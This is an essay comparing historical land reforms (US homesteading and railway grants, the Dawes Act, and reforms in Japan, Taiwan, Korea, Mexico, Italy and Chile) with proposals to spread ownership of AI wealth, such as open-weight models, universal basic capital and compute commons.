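Federal land grants to railways allow a cleaner comparison. To pay for railways without raising taxes, Congress gave the companies every other square mile of land near their tracks, in a checkerboard pattern. Homesteaders could claim squares that the government kept, while the railways could sell theirs in any quantity to anyone. The split followed numbers that surveyors had assigned to the squares long before, so the two sets of land did not differ in quality on average.

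Cory Smith used this pattern to study the Plains and the Rocky Mountain states. In one Nebraska county, the typical first owner of a railway square held 3.7 times as much land as the owner of a neighboring square (Smith 2020, *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development*). Large owners often lived elsewhere and left the farming to sharecroppers. Neither side had much reason to invest, because the other would take part of the gain. In 1940, railway squares in 40 Nebraska and Kansas counties still had about a quarter fewer farmhouses than neighboring squares. The final version, *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* (Smith 2026), reports that squares where ownership was once concentrated have 4.5% lower land values today and 23% less fixed capital, such as buildings.

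This is good evidence that the rules for handing out land had lasting effects, since the squares were otherwise alike. But Smith found little sign that the large owners took over politics. Compared with homesteaders, they had fewer schools and other public buildings on their squares, paid taxes sooner, and were slightly less likely to run for office. The historian Paul Gates, by contrast, had argued that land speculators used local government to serve their own interests and resisted taxes.

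Smith's political records come from a few counties, and comparing neighbouring squares can miss the kind of influence that Gates described. Neighbouring squares have the same county commissioners, tax rate and sheriff. If a landlord controlled the county, the homesteader next door would live under the same bad government, and the comparison would show no difference. Smith's results are, however, evidence against the idea that landlords steered schools toward their own tenants. Ramcharan's county figures are better suited to detecting landlord control of a county government, but they are much weaker evidence about cause.

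Small farmers on the Plains and in the Midwest won some political fights. In the 1870s they pushed Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin to regulate what railways and grain warehouses charged. In North Dakota a farmers' movement, the Nonpartisan League, won control of the state and in 1919 founded a state-owned bank and grain mill that still operate. But these farmers organised because owning land had not made them independent. They relied on one railway to carry the crop, a local warehouse to store it and a distant lender to finance the next one. Someone who owns a copy of an AI model but has to rent the machines that run it is in a similar position. Farmers also may not have needed to own land to organise, since Texas tenant farmers were among the main supporters of the Populist Party in the 1890s.

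### What free land did for the people who got it

The argument from independence depends on a grant of property giving a poor family a lasting living. Georgia ran something close to an experiment on this in 1832, when it used a lottery to distribute land taken from the Cherokee. Nearly every eligible white man entered. The state excluded Native Americans and all Black people, enslaved or free. Federal troops later forced the Cherokee west on the Trail of Tears.

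Winners did not have to live on the land and could sell their claims at once. Bleakley and Ferrie traced more than 14,000 of the eligible men to the 1850 census. Eighteen years after the draw, winners were on average about $700 richer than losers, close to the wealth of the typical man in the sample. But the poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. The gains had moved men from the middle of the distribution to the top, so wealth was more unequal among winners than among losers, even though the lottery was open to almost all white men.

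Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that some people were better at holding on to wealth, but their data can't show whether this was through skill, patience or caution. The 1850 census also recorded only land and slaves, so a man who used his winnings to clear debts or buy livestock would appear to have kept nothing, and part of the average gain may have consisted of enslaved people. *Shocking Behavior*, a fifty-year follow-up of the same lottery, reports that winners had slightly more children than other men but did not send them to school more. These findings are discouraging for a policy meant to produce independent citizens, especially because the poorest winners, who most needed independence from an employer or creditor, seem to have gained least.

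Homesteaders, unlike lottery winners, had to stay and farm, and Mattheis and Raz tested the effect of that condition. They studied part of southern Kansas where the Osage tribe had ceded land on terms that required the government to sell it. Inside the ceded area, settlers paid $1.25 an acre for up to 160 acres and received title immediately. Outside it, they could get the same amount free if they worked it for five years. The boundary was a straight line drawn on a map, so soil and climate were much the same on both sides.

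The homesteaded side is poorer today. House values and rents there were about half a standard deviation lower in 1990. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of land homesteaded was associated with income per person about 0.18 standard deviations lower in 2000. The two sides were similar by 1900 and began to diverge after 1910. Mattheis and Raz think the five-year rule attracted and kept committed farmers, whose families were slower to move into manufacturing and other work as the economy changed. There is no such gap along a stretch of the boundary where settlers had bought land on both sides.

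The result is weak evidence about concentrated ownership, because both sides began with small owner-occupied farms. It also can't show whether the country as a whole would have been richer without the Act, since towns on one side may have drawn people and businesses from the other. It does show that property rules can tie people to an occupation after it stops being the best one. Families who stayed on their land may have had no landlord, but by the 1940s they were earning less than people a few miles away.

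### The Dawes Act

Reformers who admired homesteaders wanted Native Americans to become homesteaders too. Senator Henry Dawes of Massachusetts had visited the Cherokee Nation and reported in 1885 that every family had a home and that the nation owed no debts. He still thought the system defective because the tribe owned the land in common, which he said gave people no reason to make their homes better than their neighbours'. Others wanted the land. The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, served both aims.

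Under the Act the president could divide a reservation into individual farms, called allotments. The head of a family received 160 acres, and others received smaller plots. The government held each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell the land and counties could not tax it. The government could buy the remaining land, which it called surplus, and open it to white settlers. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the tribe's consent.

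Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. John Collier, the federal commissioner of Indian affairs, gave Congress those figures while arguing for an end to allotment. Historians usually attribute about 60 million acres of the loss to surplus land and other cessions, and about 27 million to land that individual owners lost, roughly two thirds of all allotted land. Some loss would have happened anyway, because tribal holdings had been shrinking for decades before 1887 and settlers and railways wanted what was left. But the land that individuals lost had stayed in Native ownership when tribal land was divided, and they lost it mainly after the trust protection ended.

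Owners lost their land most directly by selling it. In 1906 Congress let the Interior Department end the trust early for anyone it judged competent. From 1917 the department gave full title to many people of partly white ancestry without waiting for them to ask. Most owners had little money for equipment and had trouble borrowing, so a cash offer was hard to refuse. When an owner died, the heirs might each receive a small fraction of a farm, and selling the farm was often the only practical way to divide it.

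Full title also let merchants and banks lend against the land and take it if the borrower failed to pay. Counties could tax it, and a family that lived partly by hunting, gathering or grazing might have plenty of land but almost no cash. If the family missed its tax payments, the county sold the farm. Some owners first learned that they held a taxable title when officials came to collect.

Fraud was worst in eastern Oklahoma, where Congress had dismantled the governments of the Cherokee, Creek and other nations and divided their land, some of which held oil. Local courts appointed white guardians for children and for adults they judged incompetent. Guardians leased or sold their wards' land on poor terms and charged heavy fees. Some buyers forged deeds or paid people a few dollars to sign documents they could not read. Victims had to take their complaints to the same local courts.

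The Dawes Act gave land to individuals while dismantling the tribal governments that might have defended their property. Theodore Roosevelt recognized this in 1901 when he called the act "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass". A tribe that owned its land in common could negotiate, hire lawyers and refuse to sell, whereas an individual owner had to deal with the buyer, the bank and the county alone. Harrington would have expected the act to strengthen its recipients, since more individuals owned land than before. The result fits better with Madison's view that the state governments behind the militia mattered more than its weapons.

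### When small ownership lasted

Small farms lasted where they could support a family and the family had money to work them. In the driest parts of the Plains, 160 acres was often too little, and many owners sold to larger neighbours after a run of bad years. According to research cited by Ramcharan, small farmers had done too little to protect their soil before the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, partly because they lacked credit and partly because each bore only some of the damage when soil blew away. Large farms absorbed many small farms afterwards.

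Owners who lived on their farms were slow to sell, because selling meant losing a home as well as a field. In Merrick County, Nebraska, the squares open to homesteaders had 37% more rural households than the railway squares in 1940, and still had 33% more in 1964, although the countryside was losing people throughout. Small farms were harder to keep near rich landowners. By the early 1900s, properties on homestead squares inside the railway zones were 24% larger than properties on public land just outside them, because landlords had been buying up the farms next door. Land ownership could also become less concentrated. In another Nebraska county, properties on the railway squares were at first about twice the size of the others, but the gap shrank to about 14% by 1940, after the cattle company that had bought much of the land went bankrupt.

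A large company would gain little by buying up other people's copies of an AI model. Computers are more like farms, because their owners can sell them, fall behind on the payments or find that they can't afford to run them.

Legal protection mattered as well. Texas passed a law in 1839 that shielded a family's home from most creditors, and other states followed. Homesteaders also voted for the officials who assessed their land and could expect local judges and juries to recognise their titles. The Native owners who lost their farms usually had neither advantage, and freed people in the South had them only briefly. In these cases, people already needed some political power to keep their property.

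Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended the trust on remaining Native land indefinitely. Owners could no longer lose it through tax sales or foreclosure, and they could not sell it without federal approval. The restriction kept tens of millions of acres in Native hands but left their owners dependent on the permission of federal officials.

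## Did land reforms elsewhere weaken powerful groups or strengthen governments?

The Homestead Act took very little from America's landlords, and the planters who had ruled the South kept most of their estates. Other governments broke up a ruling class's land. After 1945, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan forced landlords to sell most of their rented-out land to the tenants who farmed it, and Italy and several Latin American countries also carried out land reforms. The landlords usually lost power. It is less clear whether the farmers gained any, because the governments that handed out the land often became stronger.

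### Forced sales in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

In April 1946 about two thirds of Japanese farmers rented some or all of their land, and rent commonly took 50 to 60% of the crop. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine*, describe how the American occupation under General Douglas MacArthur ended this within three years. A law of October 1946 let landlords who lived locally keep one hectare, about two and a half acres, and made absentee landlords sell everything. The government bought the rest and resold it to the tenants who farmed it. It fixed the price of rice paddy at 40 times the 1945 rent, but consumer prices rose about sevenfold in 1946 and doubled in 1947. The fixed price had by then lost more than nine tenths of its real value, so many landlords gave up their land for almost nothing.

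In Japan's land reform, each village, town and city had a land commission that decided which fields to transfer. Tenants elected five of its members, landlords three and owner-farmers two, and local governments appointed a few more. About 38% of the country's farmland changed hands, and the share that tenants farmed fell from 46% to 10%.

The Kuomintang, the Chinese nationalist party that had fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the civil war, carried out land reform there in 1953. Rents averaged more than half the harvest and sometimes reached 70%, according to Taiwan Today. The new law let each landlord keep about three hectares of medium-quality paddy and paid for the rest in bonds and shares in state-owned companies instead of cash. The government overvalued both, and ordinary holders struggled to sell them because Taiwan had no public market for either. About 195,000 tenant families received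 land, and the share of farmland under tenancy fell from 41% to 10%.

South Korea redistributed land in two stages. The American military government and its Korean successor first sold off farms that Japanese owners had left behind, which made up almost 30% of all tenanted land. A 1949 law then capped holdings at about three hectares and took the excess from Korean landlords. War broke out the next year, and inflation wiped out much of the value of the bonds the landlords received. About half of Korean farm families owned no land in 1945, but by the mid-1960s fewer than one in ten owned none.

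The people who imposed these reforms owed the landlords nothing. MacArthur answered to Washington, and the Kuomintang's leaders were exiles with few ties to Taiwan's landed families. *The greatest good for the greatest number*, a thesis on American land policy in Asia, points out that the United States was itself the largest landowner in Korea at the time. It also shows Jefferson's influence on the American officials, who regarded equal landownership as good in itself. They had a strategic motive too. Communists had won over poor peasants in Russia and China by promising them land, and Wolf Ladejinsky, the American who advised on the Japanese and Taiwanese reforms, wanted to make the same offer without collective farms. India, the Philippines and South Vietnam also passed land reforms, but landlords there had allies in government and the reforms achieved little.

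### What the ruling parties gained

Taiwan's new farm owners lived under martial law until 1987. South Korea's lived under Syngman Rhee until student-led protests forced him out in 1960, and then for most of the next 27 years under governments led by former army officers. Both countries had distributed farmland very widely, but for more than thirty years this did not give their citizens a way to remove their rulers. The pressure to end the dictatorships came mainly from students, city workers and the urban middle class.

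Owning land seems to have made farmers friendlier to whoever governed. Chiang, Fan and Hsu compared 6,408 Japanese localities in the 1955 general election. Where the share of households receiving land was one standard deviation (24.5 percentage points) higher, the two main conservative parties' vote share was about 1.5 points higher and the Socialists' was 1.5 points lower, after adjusting for how each locality had voted in 1947. In the average locality, 49% of households received land, which implies that the reform added about three points to the conservative vote. The conservatives' combined vote rose by thirteen points between the two elections.

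To check that the reform caused the shift, Chiang and colleagues also predicted each locality's share of new owners from how much of its land was flat, since tenancy was more common on the plains. This method gives an effect about four times as large. Such a large gap casts doubt on the estimates, and flat places may well have differed in other ways that affected votes. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

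In four Taiwanese elections between 1972 and 1980, the Kuomintang did better where more tenants had received land and worse where more landlords had lost it. These were not free elections. The party allowed no real rivals, so opponents had to run as independents, and it often manipulated the results.

Chiang, Fan and Hsu conclude that people with land to lose wanted stability. In Taiwanese surveys, people from heavily reformed areas were more hostile than others to opposition parties and dissenting groups. Their economic views were much the same as other people's, so ownership had not turned them into believers in free markets. Gratitude does not explain the Japanese case, where the Socialists lost votes from the reform even though a Socialist prime minister led the government during part of it. Aristotle similarly observed that farmers put up with tyrants as long as nobody touched their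 property.

Landowners in a democracy could at least get favourable policies in return for their support. Japan's conservative Liberal Democratic Party, formed in 1955, kept its farm vote for decades by buying rice at high prices and keeping foreign rice out. Taiwan's government controlled the supply of chemical fertiliser and until 1973 made farmers pay for it in rice, at a rate that favoured the state. Farmers in both countries owned similarly small farms with similar security, and the main difference was that Japanese farmers could vote their government out.

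The Kuomintang also used the reform to extend its control into the villages. While redistributing land, the party reorganised Taiwan's farmers' associations, which supplied credit and handled crops. Luo (2025), in *Redistributing Power*, matched township records of both reforms and found that the party drew in more of the new owners where it had redistributed more land. But it failed to purge the old landlords from the ordinary membership. It let them keep some local influence to avoid unrest, so the former tenants had to share the associations with their old landlords.

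### Why dictators redistribute more land

In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus used records from around the world going back to 1900 and found that dictatorships redistribute land more often than democracies. Aristotle's reasoning would suggest the opposite, since he thought that poor majorities in democracies would be tempted to divide up the property of the rich.

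In his explanation, land reform requires that the people running the government be separate from the big landowners and face few institutions that can stop them. Democracies often don't meet the second condition, because landowners can use courts, upper houses and party funding to block or dilute a reform. By seizing estates, a dictator without those obstacles ruins a class rich enough to pay for his overthrow and creates a large group of people with new land that they may lose if he falls.

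The book's index lists four origins of such a split between rulers and landowners: a diversifying economy, a government's drive for autonomy, ethnic difference and foreign occupation. Japan is a case of foreign occupation, and Taiwan, under its exiled government, comes close. In Egypt, army officers overthrew the king in July 1952 and by September had passed a law limiting estates, which hit the royal family and the great landowners who had dominated parliament. In Peru, the generals who seized power in 1968 broke up most of the large estates over the following decade. They gave much of the land to state-supervised co-operatives, so many labourers now worked under a government manager instead of a landlord.

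The theory is harder to test than the basic pattern because researchers have to judge whether the rulers and landowners had really split, and the clearest sign of a split is often the reform itself. Albertus devotes part of the book to this problem. Many dictators have also sided with landlords, as the theory allows. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) also concludes that reform is easiest for centralised dictatorships with divided elites, and adds that some undertake it mainly to prevent democracy.

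In his doctoral thesis, *Political regimes and redistribution*, Albertus (2011) found that democracies do redistribute land when the old elite is weak at the time of transition, for instance after a revolution. In *When Redistribution Backfires Politically*, Albertus and Schouela (2025) found that Portugal's land reform hurt its sponsors politically where many people qualified for land but did not get any.

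Communist China went furthest in using land reform to strengthen the ruling party. Hao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Land Reform and Political Recruitment*, compared counties that the reform reached at different times and found that Communist Party membership and the number of party branches rose when it arrived. The campaign also broke up the institutions through which the old elites had run villages. Within a few years the party had taken the land back for collective farms. Ladejinsky (1964), in *Agrarian Reform in Asia*, called the peasants' time as owners "exhilarating but all-too-brief".

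Albertus's later book, *Land Power* (2025), pays more attention to the kind of reform, sorting the land reforms of the past two centuries into four types: giving land to settlers, collectivising it, turning it over to co-operatives, and giving it to the people already farming it, as in East Asia. Albertus judges the last type by far the most successful for economic development. He blames settler reforms like America's for lasting racial inequality, and collectives and co-operatives for holding back rural development. But the type he favours succeeded in Taiwan and South Korea under governments that jailed their opponents.

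### How Chile's landlords lost their votes

Landlords in Chile lost much of their political power before anyone took their land. Until 1958 each party printed its own ballot papers, so anyone watching could see which party's paper a man asked for. The big estates housed permanent workers called *inquilinos*, who lived better than migrant labourers but would have to join them if the owner evicted them. Because only literate men could register to vote, owners taught these workers to sign their names and then took them to the polls.

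Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, explain why employers could control their workers' votes cheaply. Employers who cannot watch their workers all day often pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if they are fired. An employer who already pays this premium can threaten to fire workers for how they vote as well as for laziness, and so get their votes for less than a party would have to pay the workers directly. He can then deliver a whole estate's votes to a party in return for money or favorable policies.

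In May 1958, a Chilean law replaced separate party ballots with a single official one. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of the country's 295 municipalities. The right's vote share fell by 30 percentage points in municipalities with more *inquilinos* (tenant workers on estates) than the median, and by 16 points in the others. In 1957, municipalities with one standard deviation more *inquilinos* among their voters gave the right about six more points, but by 1965 this difference had disappeared. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share fell from 70% to under 23%.

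Around the time the secret ballot was introduced, many more Chileans also registered to vote, and the Christian Democrats, who appealed to rural voters, were rising fast. Some of the estimates lose statistical significance when each province can follow its own trend. But a general swing to the centre would not by itself explain why estates with resident workers swung so much further. Land prices may also be evidence that landlords controlled votes. In an earlier version of the paper, Baland and Robinson calculated that political control had made up about 25% of the value of Chilean farmland before 1958, which would mean that buyers had been paying for control over votes as well as for the land itself. The 2006 version tests only how people voted.

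In Chile, the secret ballot ended landlords' control over voters without redistributing any land. That control had protected their estates for decades, and without it they could no longer fill congress with their allies. A Christian Democratic government passed a strong land reform law in 1967, and Salvador Allende's socialist government expropriated most of the remaining large estates. The landlords recovered land only after the army overthrew Allende in 1973. The dictatorship that followed returned about a third of the expropriated land.

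### Full title and conditional title

Chilean workers depended on a landlord for their jobs and homes. Farmers who receive land from a government can come to depend on that government in much the same way. Whether they do depends largely on the terms of the grant.

An owner with full title can sell the land, rent it out, borrow against it and leave it to anyone. Conditional title comes without some of these rights. The government may forbid sales, or evict owners who break its rules. It may also grant full title but control the credit or fertiliser farmers need, or the only buyer for their crops. Either way, owners have reason to fear officials.

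Mexico's land reform combined both kinds of control. After the revolution of 1910, its governments transferred about 103 million hectares, over half the country, to some 32,000 village communities (*ejidos*) with 3.5 million families. *Are land reforms granting complete property rights politically risky* (de Janvry, Gonzalez-Navarro and Sadoulet, 2014) describes the terms. A family could farm its plot but could not sell, rent or mortgage it, or hire workers on it. It could leave the plot to only one heir, and could lose it by leaving it idle for two years. State companies supplied credit, inputs and insurance, and bought the surplus. Local bosses tied to the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) were expected to deliver the community's votes as a bloc, and public money went to loyal communities. The PRI held power for over seventy years.

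Economists have long argued that such restrictions make land less productive, since farmers invest less in land they cannot borrow against or be sure of keeping. In *The three puzzles of land reform*, Alain de Janvry and Elisabeth Sadoulet think governments accepted this loss deliberately, because beneficiaries who need state support to farm their land productively remain under the control of the party that provides it.

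By 1992 Mexico was negotiating a free trade agreement with the United States and Canada, and the government had cut much of its support to the *ejidos* after a debt crisis. PRI officials who cared more about efficiency than control changed the constitution. Between 1993 and 2006 the state certified individual plots in 92% of *ejidos*. Owners could now rent out their plots, hire workers and sell to other members, and a community could vote to convert its land into ordinary private property.

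De Janvry, Gonzalez-Navarro and Sadoulet followed about 19,000 electoral districts through six congressional elections and compared those certified earlier with those certified later. Certification raised the vote share of the PAN, the pro-market party that was the PRI's main rival, by about 1.5 percentage points, on an average of 21.4 percent. The effect grew to about 4.4 points after fifteen years. It was larger near cities, where land was worth more, and smaller where farmers grew mostly maize and beans, which the state had long supported. Voters did not reward whichever party was in office when they received their certificates.

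A 1.5-point shift is modest, and the PRI's loss of the presidency in 2000 had many other causes. A related paper by Gonzalez-Navarro, de Janvry and Sadoulet, *Mexico's land certification program*, reported no evidence that certificates cost the party in power votes. The two results need not conflict, because the party in power changed partway through. The safest reading is that secure title weakened the old ruling party a little, after the withdrawal of state support had already weakened it.

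Italy is more troubling because farmers became dependent even though the government could not easily take the land back. In 1950 the governing Christian Democrats, who feared that rural workers would join the Communists, passed a law expropriating large, inefficient estates in selected areas. In the average town, seven owners lost land and about 200 people gained it. *Harvesting Votes* (Caprettini, Casaburi and Venturini, 2023) studies the political results by comparing towns just inside and just outside the reform boundaries. The comparison covers only two areas in the centre and north, because landlords in the south had lobbied to move the boundary.

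In the 406 towns within 20 kilometres of the line, voting trends were similar on both sides before the reform. In the first election afterwards, the Christian Democrats won two to four percentage points more on the reform side than the roughly 36% they would otherwise have had, and they kept the advantage for four decades. A rough calculation that assumes three voters per family suggests that the reform won over 56% to 73% of the recipients who had not already supported the party. Towns on the reform side also followed the party on an issue unrelated to land, voting more heavily against divorce in a 1974 referendum.

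Recipients bought their plots with thirty-year state loans. They could not repay early, and they could not sell or rent out the land until the loan was repaid. Party appointees ran the boards that chose the recipients, and surviving application forms show that they rejected known Communists. But by the 1970s the original recipients were ageing, and nobody was going to confiscate a farm because of how its owner voted. Caprettini, Casaburi and Venturini suspect that services sustained loyalty to the party.

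The Christian Democrats worked through Coldiretti, an association of small farmers that sold them seed and supplies, arranged credit and helped with taxes. From 1954 Coldiretti also dominated a network of more than eight thousand local health funds. It held over 90% of the seats on their boards, which had to approve farmers' hospital stays. Farmers who had received land were about 52% more likely to back Coldiretti than farmers who already owned theirs. Caprettini and colleagues cannot prove that Coldiretti's role explains the votes, since other channels may have mattered too, but the alternative explanations fit the evidence less well. The reform left no lasting difference in income. And if people had simply become conservative, they should have moved to the new parties of the right when a corruption scandal destroyed the Christian Democrats in the early 1990s, but the reform towns gave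 those parties no special support.

The restrictions also had a decent purpose, since a ban on sales stops a landlord from buying back his estate one desperate family at a time. Native American allotments were lost in roughly this way after the trust protection ended. Compared with full title, a conditional title gives the owner more protection from creditors and buyers but leaves him more dependent on officials, so its effect depends a good deal on whether those officials answer to voters or to a single party.

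Owners do not always turn conservative either. *Land reform and agrarian socialism in interwar Europe* (2024) reports that in 1930s Spain, permanent transfers of land raised the left's vote more than other kinds of reform did. The left had promised the land and the right threatened to take it back, so the farmers, like those in Japan, may have been voting to keep their fields.

### Does equal land make democracy more likely?

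Many scholars have asked whether countries where few people own the land are less likely to become democracies. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), Carles Boix argued that rich people resist democracy because poor voters will tax them, and that landowners resist hardest because they cannot move their land abroad. He found that countries with many family farms were more likely to become and remain democracies.

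Ben Ansell and David Samuels partly accept this in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). In their data, which run from the nineteenth century to the early 2000s, unequal land makes democracy less likely, but unequal income makes it more likely. They argue that merchants and factory owners who grew rich without a share in the government feared that a state run by landlords would seize their wealth, so they demanded a parliament to protect it. In this account, democracy comes from a conflict between two rich groups, much as land reform does in Albertus's.

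Daniel Ziblatt tested the landlord side of the argument in Prussia, which gave the richest taxpayers far more voting power than everyone else until 1918. In a 2008 article on a 1912 parliamentary vote, he found that members from districts with more concentrated land were less likely to support reforming this system. His *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) contrasts Prussia with Britain, where land was among the most concentrated in Europe but aristocrats gave way to a mass electorate fairly peacefully. Ziblatt attributes this to their well-organised Conservative Party, which could win elections. Prussia's landowners had no such party and relied on rigging the rules.

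Findings from within single countries have held up best. Landlords who depended on a captive workforce obstructed free voting in Prussia and Chile, and the American county studies suggest that they also held down spending on schools. The worldwide relationship is less consistent. In *Landowners and Democracy* (2017), Albertus used data since 1930 on how far each country's agriculture relied on a controlled labour force. He found that such agriculture hurt democracy in the earlier decades, but that the effect began to turn positive from about the 1970s. He suggests that landowners had watched dictators seize estates and decided that a constitution would protect them better. The claim about income inequality has held up even less well. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found in 2012 that conflict over redistribution played a part in only about half of the democratic transitions they examined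 between 1980 and 2000.

None of these studies shows that dividing land causes democracy. Taiwan and South Korea became democracies more than three decades after their land reforms, and India has been a democracy for most of its history with only weak land reform. Cross-country figures also usually measure farm size rather than ownership, the same flaw that hides landlords in the American census.

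### Who gives, and what they keep

In nearly every case, the reformers gave away somebody else's property. MacArthur gave away the land of Japanese landlords, the Kuomintang that of Taiwanese families it barely knew, and the Christian Democrats mostly that of a few owners in towns where they wanted votes. A ruler who breaks up a rival's estates gives up nothing of his own. Mexico's second reform comes closest to an exception, because the PRI gave up a means of control it had built over decades. It did so when it could no longer afford to pay for loyalty, and some of its members saw the change as a matter of economic survival.

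People who received land did best politically where they already had some power. Japanese tenants held half the elected seats on the commissions that transferred the land, and could vote freely afterwards. Taiwanese tenants received similar farms on similar terms, but from a government they could not remove.

Like the early reformers, the chip and cloud companies that favour open-weight models give up little of their own. Their rivals with closed models may lose customers but, unlike the landlords, keep what they own.

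On paper, the terms of an open-weight release are far better than an *ejidatario*'s. No inspector checks that the owner uses the downloaded file every two years, and no official can cancel it because of how the owner voted. But Italian farmers' titles were nearly as safe, and the party still kept its influence through things a farm could not provide, such as Coldiretti's health funds. Farmers who lost the use of those funds had to pay the doctor themselves. Most owners of a large AI model would similarly depend on others for rented machines and newer versions. A supplier could attach conditions to either, and how much that mattered would depend on whether the owner could go elsewhere.

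## Would owning shares in AI companies protect people as owning land was meant to?

A free copy of a model would not replace lost wages, so several proposals would give everyone a claim on the companies and machines that earn money from AI. They differ mainly in how much control they would give people. Governments have tried similar schemes. Russians and Czechs received shares in state companies in the 1990s, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982.

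### From charity to a shut-off switch

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks these proposals by how much control over capital they would give ordinary people. Trammell and Ho both work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do most human work.

Charity gives citizens the least control. Wealthy robot owners might go on supporting everyone else because each has to donate to get the other owners' co-operation, but they could renegotiate at any time. Under a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, citizens influence companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. A government that owns shares through an investment fund, called a sovereign wealth fund, can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal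 basic capital gives the shares to individual citizens, who can vote and collect dividends without going through the government.

The order is approximate. A fund with a large block of votes might influence a company more than millions of people with a few shares each, and some shares carry no votes. People could also use a basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho think there may still be a case for giving people capital directly, because many would save too little and small investors often can't buy into private firms. They also suggest that wide ownership may protect an owner's neighbours, as the American founders argued about gun ownership, because otherwise a few very rich people with self-replicating drones could dominate everyone else.

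At the far end of the ranking, citizens own particular machines or buildings and hold a device that can redirect, shut down or even destroy them. Strikes would lose their force if robots did the work, and a shareholder who objects can vote or sell while the machines keep running. The device would let owners threaten to stop work as strikers do, a power that ordinary shares barely provide. One person's device would matter little, so owners would have to act together. The threat would also fail if the company could disconnect the devices or bring in other machines.

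Trammell and Ho concede that the idea may sound cartoonish, and that badly designed ways to destroy critical infrastructure would bring immense risks. They also call the switches an intrusive and unprecedented change, and warn that nobody will get such control by default or for free. Anyone who hacked enough switches could hold a country's factories to ransom, and a government that wanted to dominate its people would first try to confiscate the switches. A switch that only paused a machine would be safer than one that destroyed it, and would work just as well in a strike.

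They are not sure people will need such a guarantee. Rich countries already support elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, and taxpayers sustain this support by funding the courts that punish tax cheats. But pensioners can vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old. The owners of an automated economy would have no similar reason to think they might one day need the payments.

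### Where the shares would come from

The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of equities, according to *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* by Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema and favours universal basic capital. Congress has created investment accounts for children that start with $1,000 of public money. Gardels would build on these with a yearly levy of about 1% of the market value of the big technology companies, which they could pay in shares.

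Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed a levy of 2.5% a year, payable in shares, to fund a basic income. He has since said he would prefer people to own a share of whatever AI creates. A fund that kept all the shares from such a levy would own a little over a fifth of each company after ten years. That would often make it the largest shareholder, so whoever cast its votes could have a lot of influence over the company.

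Gardels also describes a plan in which large companies would give 2% of their value in shares each year to a national fund. Adults who vote would receive an account that tracks the stock market, but they could not withdraw from it for at least twenty years. They would get the market's gains, while the fund would hold the shares and presumably the shareholder voting rights. Officials would also have to check who had voted. Mexico's farmers faced much harsher conditions on their land, but this account would also depend on a condition that the government set and could change.

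### What the AI Homestead would let people own

The AI Homestead that Navin Girishankar of CSIS proposes would mostly provide training and access. Workers would get vouchers and tax breaks for learning AI skills, professional licences valid across state lines, and insurance against losing a job to automation. These measures would help people earn wages without making them owners.

Two parts of the package do involve ownership. Ventures that receive federal support and use AI enough would have to give their workers equity, and a new law would treat personal data as an economic asset. Girishankar would also extend a tax break on small-company shares to businesses that use AI. This would mainly help people who already have a business or the money to invest in one.

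The most ambitious part is a "compute commons". Five companies control about 71% of the world's AI compute. In return for major federal permits and support, the largest data-centre companies would contribute some of their capacity to local pools, which entrepreneurs, schools and community colleges could use at below-market rates. Girishankar says this would give communities an ownership stake, but they would only get cheap access to machines that the companies still owned. His precedents are railways that carried mail at regulated rates and gas pipelines that must accept all customers, and neither gave its users ownership.

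The proposal does point to something AI companies need from ordinary people, because data centres require land, power, water and political consent. In one quarter of 2025, $98 billion of data centre projects were blocked or delayed. A town that can refuse a permit has leverage even if it owns no shares, though it loses much of that leverage once the data centre is running.

### Russia's vouchers

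Between 1992 and 1994 the Russian government offered every citizen a voucher, with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, and many families needed cash more than a claim on a factory. People sold their vouchers for money or vodka, and insiders ended up with them, according to the New Statesman (2016). *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) describes how Kakha Bendukidze collected a large number of vouchers and bought control of the engineering company Uralmash for a fraction of what it was worth a decade later.

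Managers also had an advantage over the public. The gas company Gazprom distributed 58.9% of its shares for vouchers: 33.9% through regional auctions that it ran itself, 15% to its workers, and 10% to the company. It later sold that 10% very cheaply to firms largely owned by relatives and associates of its executives (Treisman 2010, *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*).

People who kept their shares could still lose out, because controlling owners issued new shares that reduced everyone else's stake and in some cases expropriated outside investors. By June 2003, ten families or business groups owned 60.2% of the Russian stock market, a larger proportion than in any other country for which Guriev and Rachinsky had data. Twenty-two groups accounted for about 40% of sales and jobs in their sample of large firms. In 2002, productivity at these groups' companies grew about eight percentage points faster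 than at other privately owned Russian firms.

Popular accounts often trace these fortunes to the loans-for-shares deals that began in 1995. The government was short of money, so it borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen and let them manage its stakes in 12 large companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the lenders then auctioned the stakes, usually to themselves. They kept competitors out. The auction for the right to lend against a stake in the oil company Surgutneftegaz was held in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

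Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks people have exaggerated their importance. The 12 stakes made up only 8 to 10% of the stock market's value, and the biggest discounts went to Soviet-era managers buying into companies they already ran. Gazprom alone gave away about $2.5 billion of stock for vouchers, more than all 12 stakes were worth. Most of the concentration must therefore have come from elsewhere, including the voucher scheme that was supposed to create millions of owners.

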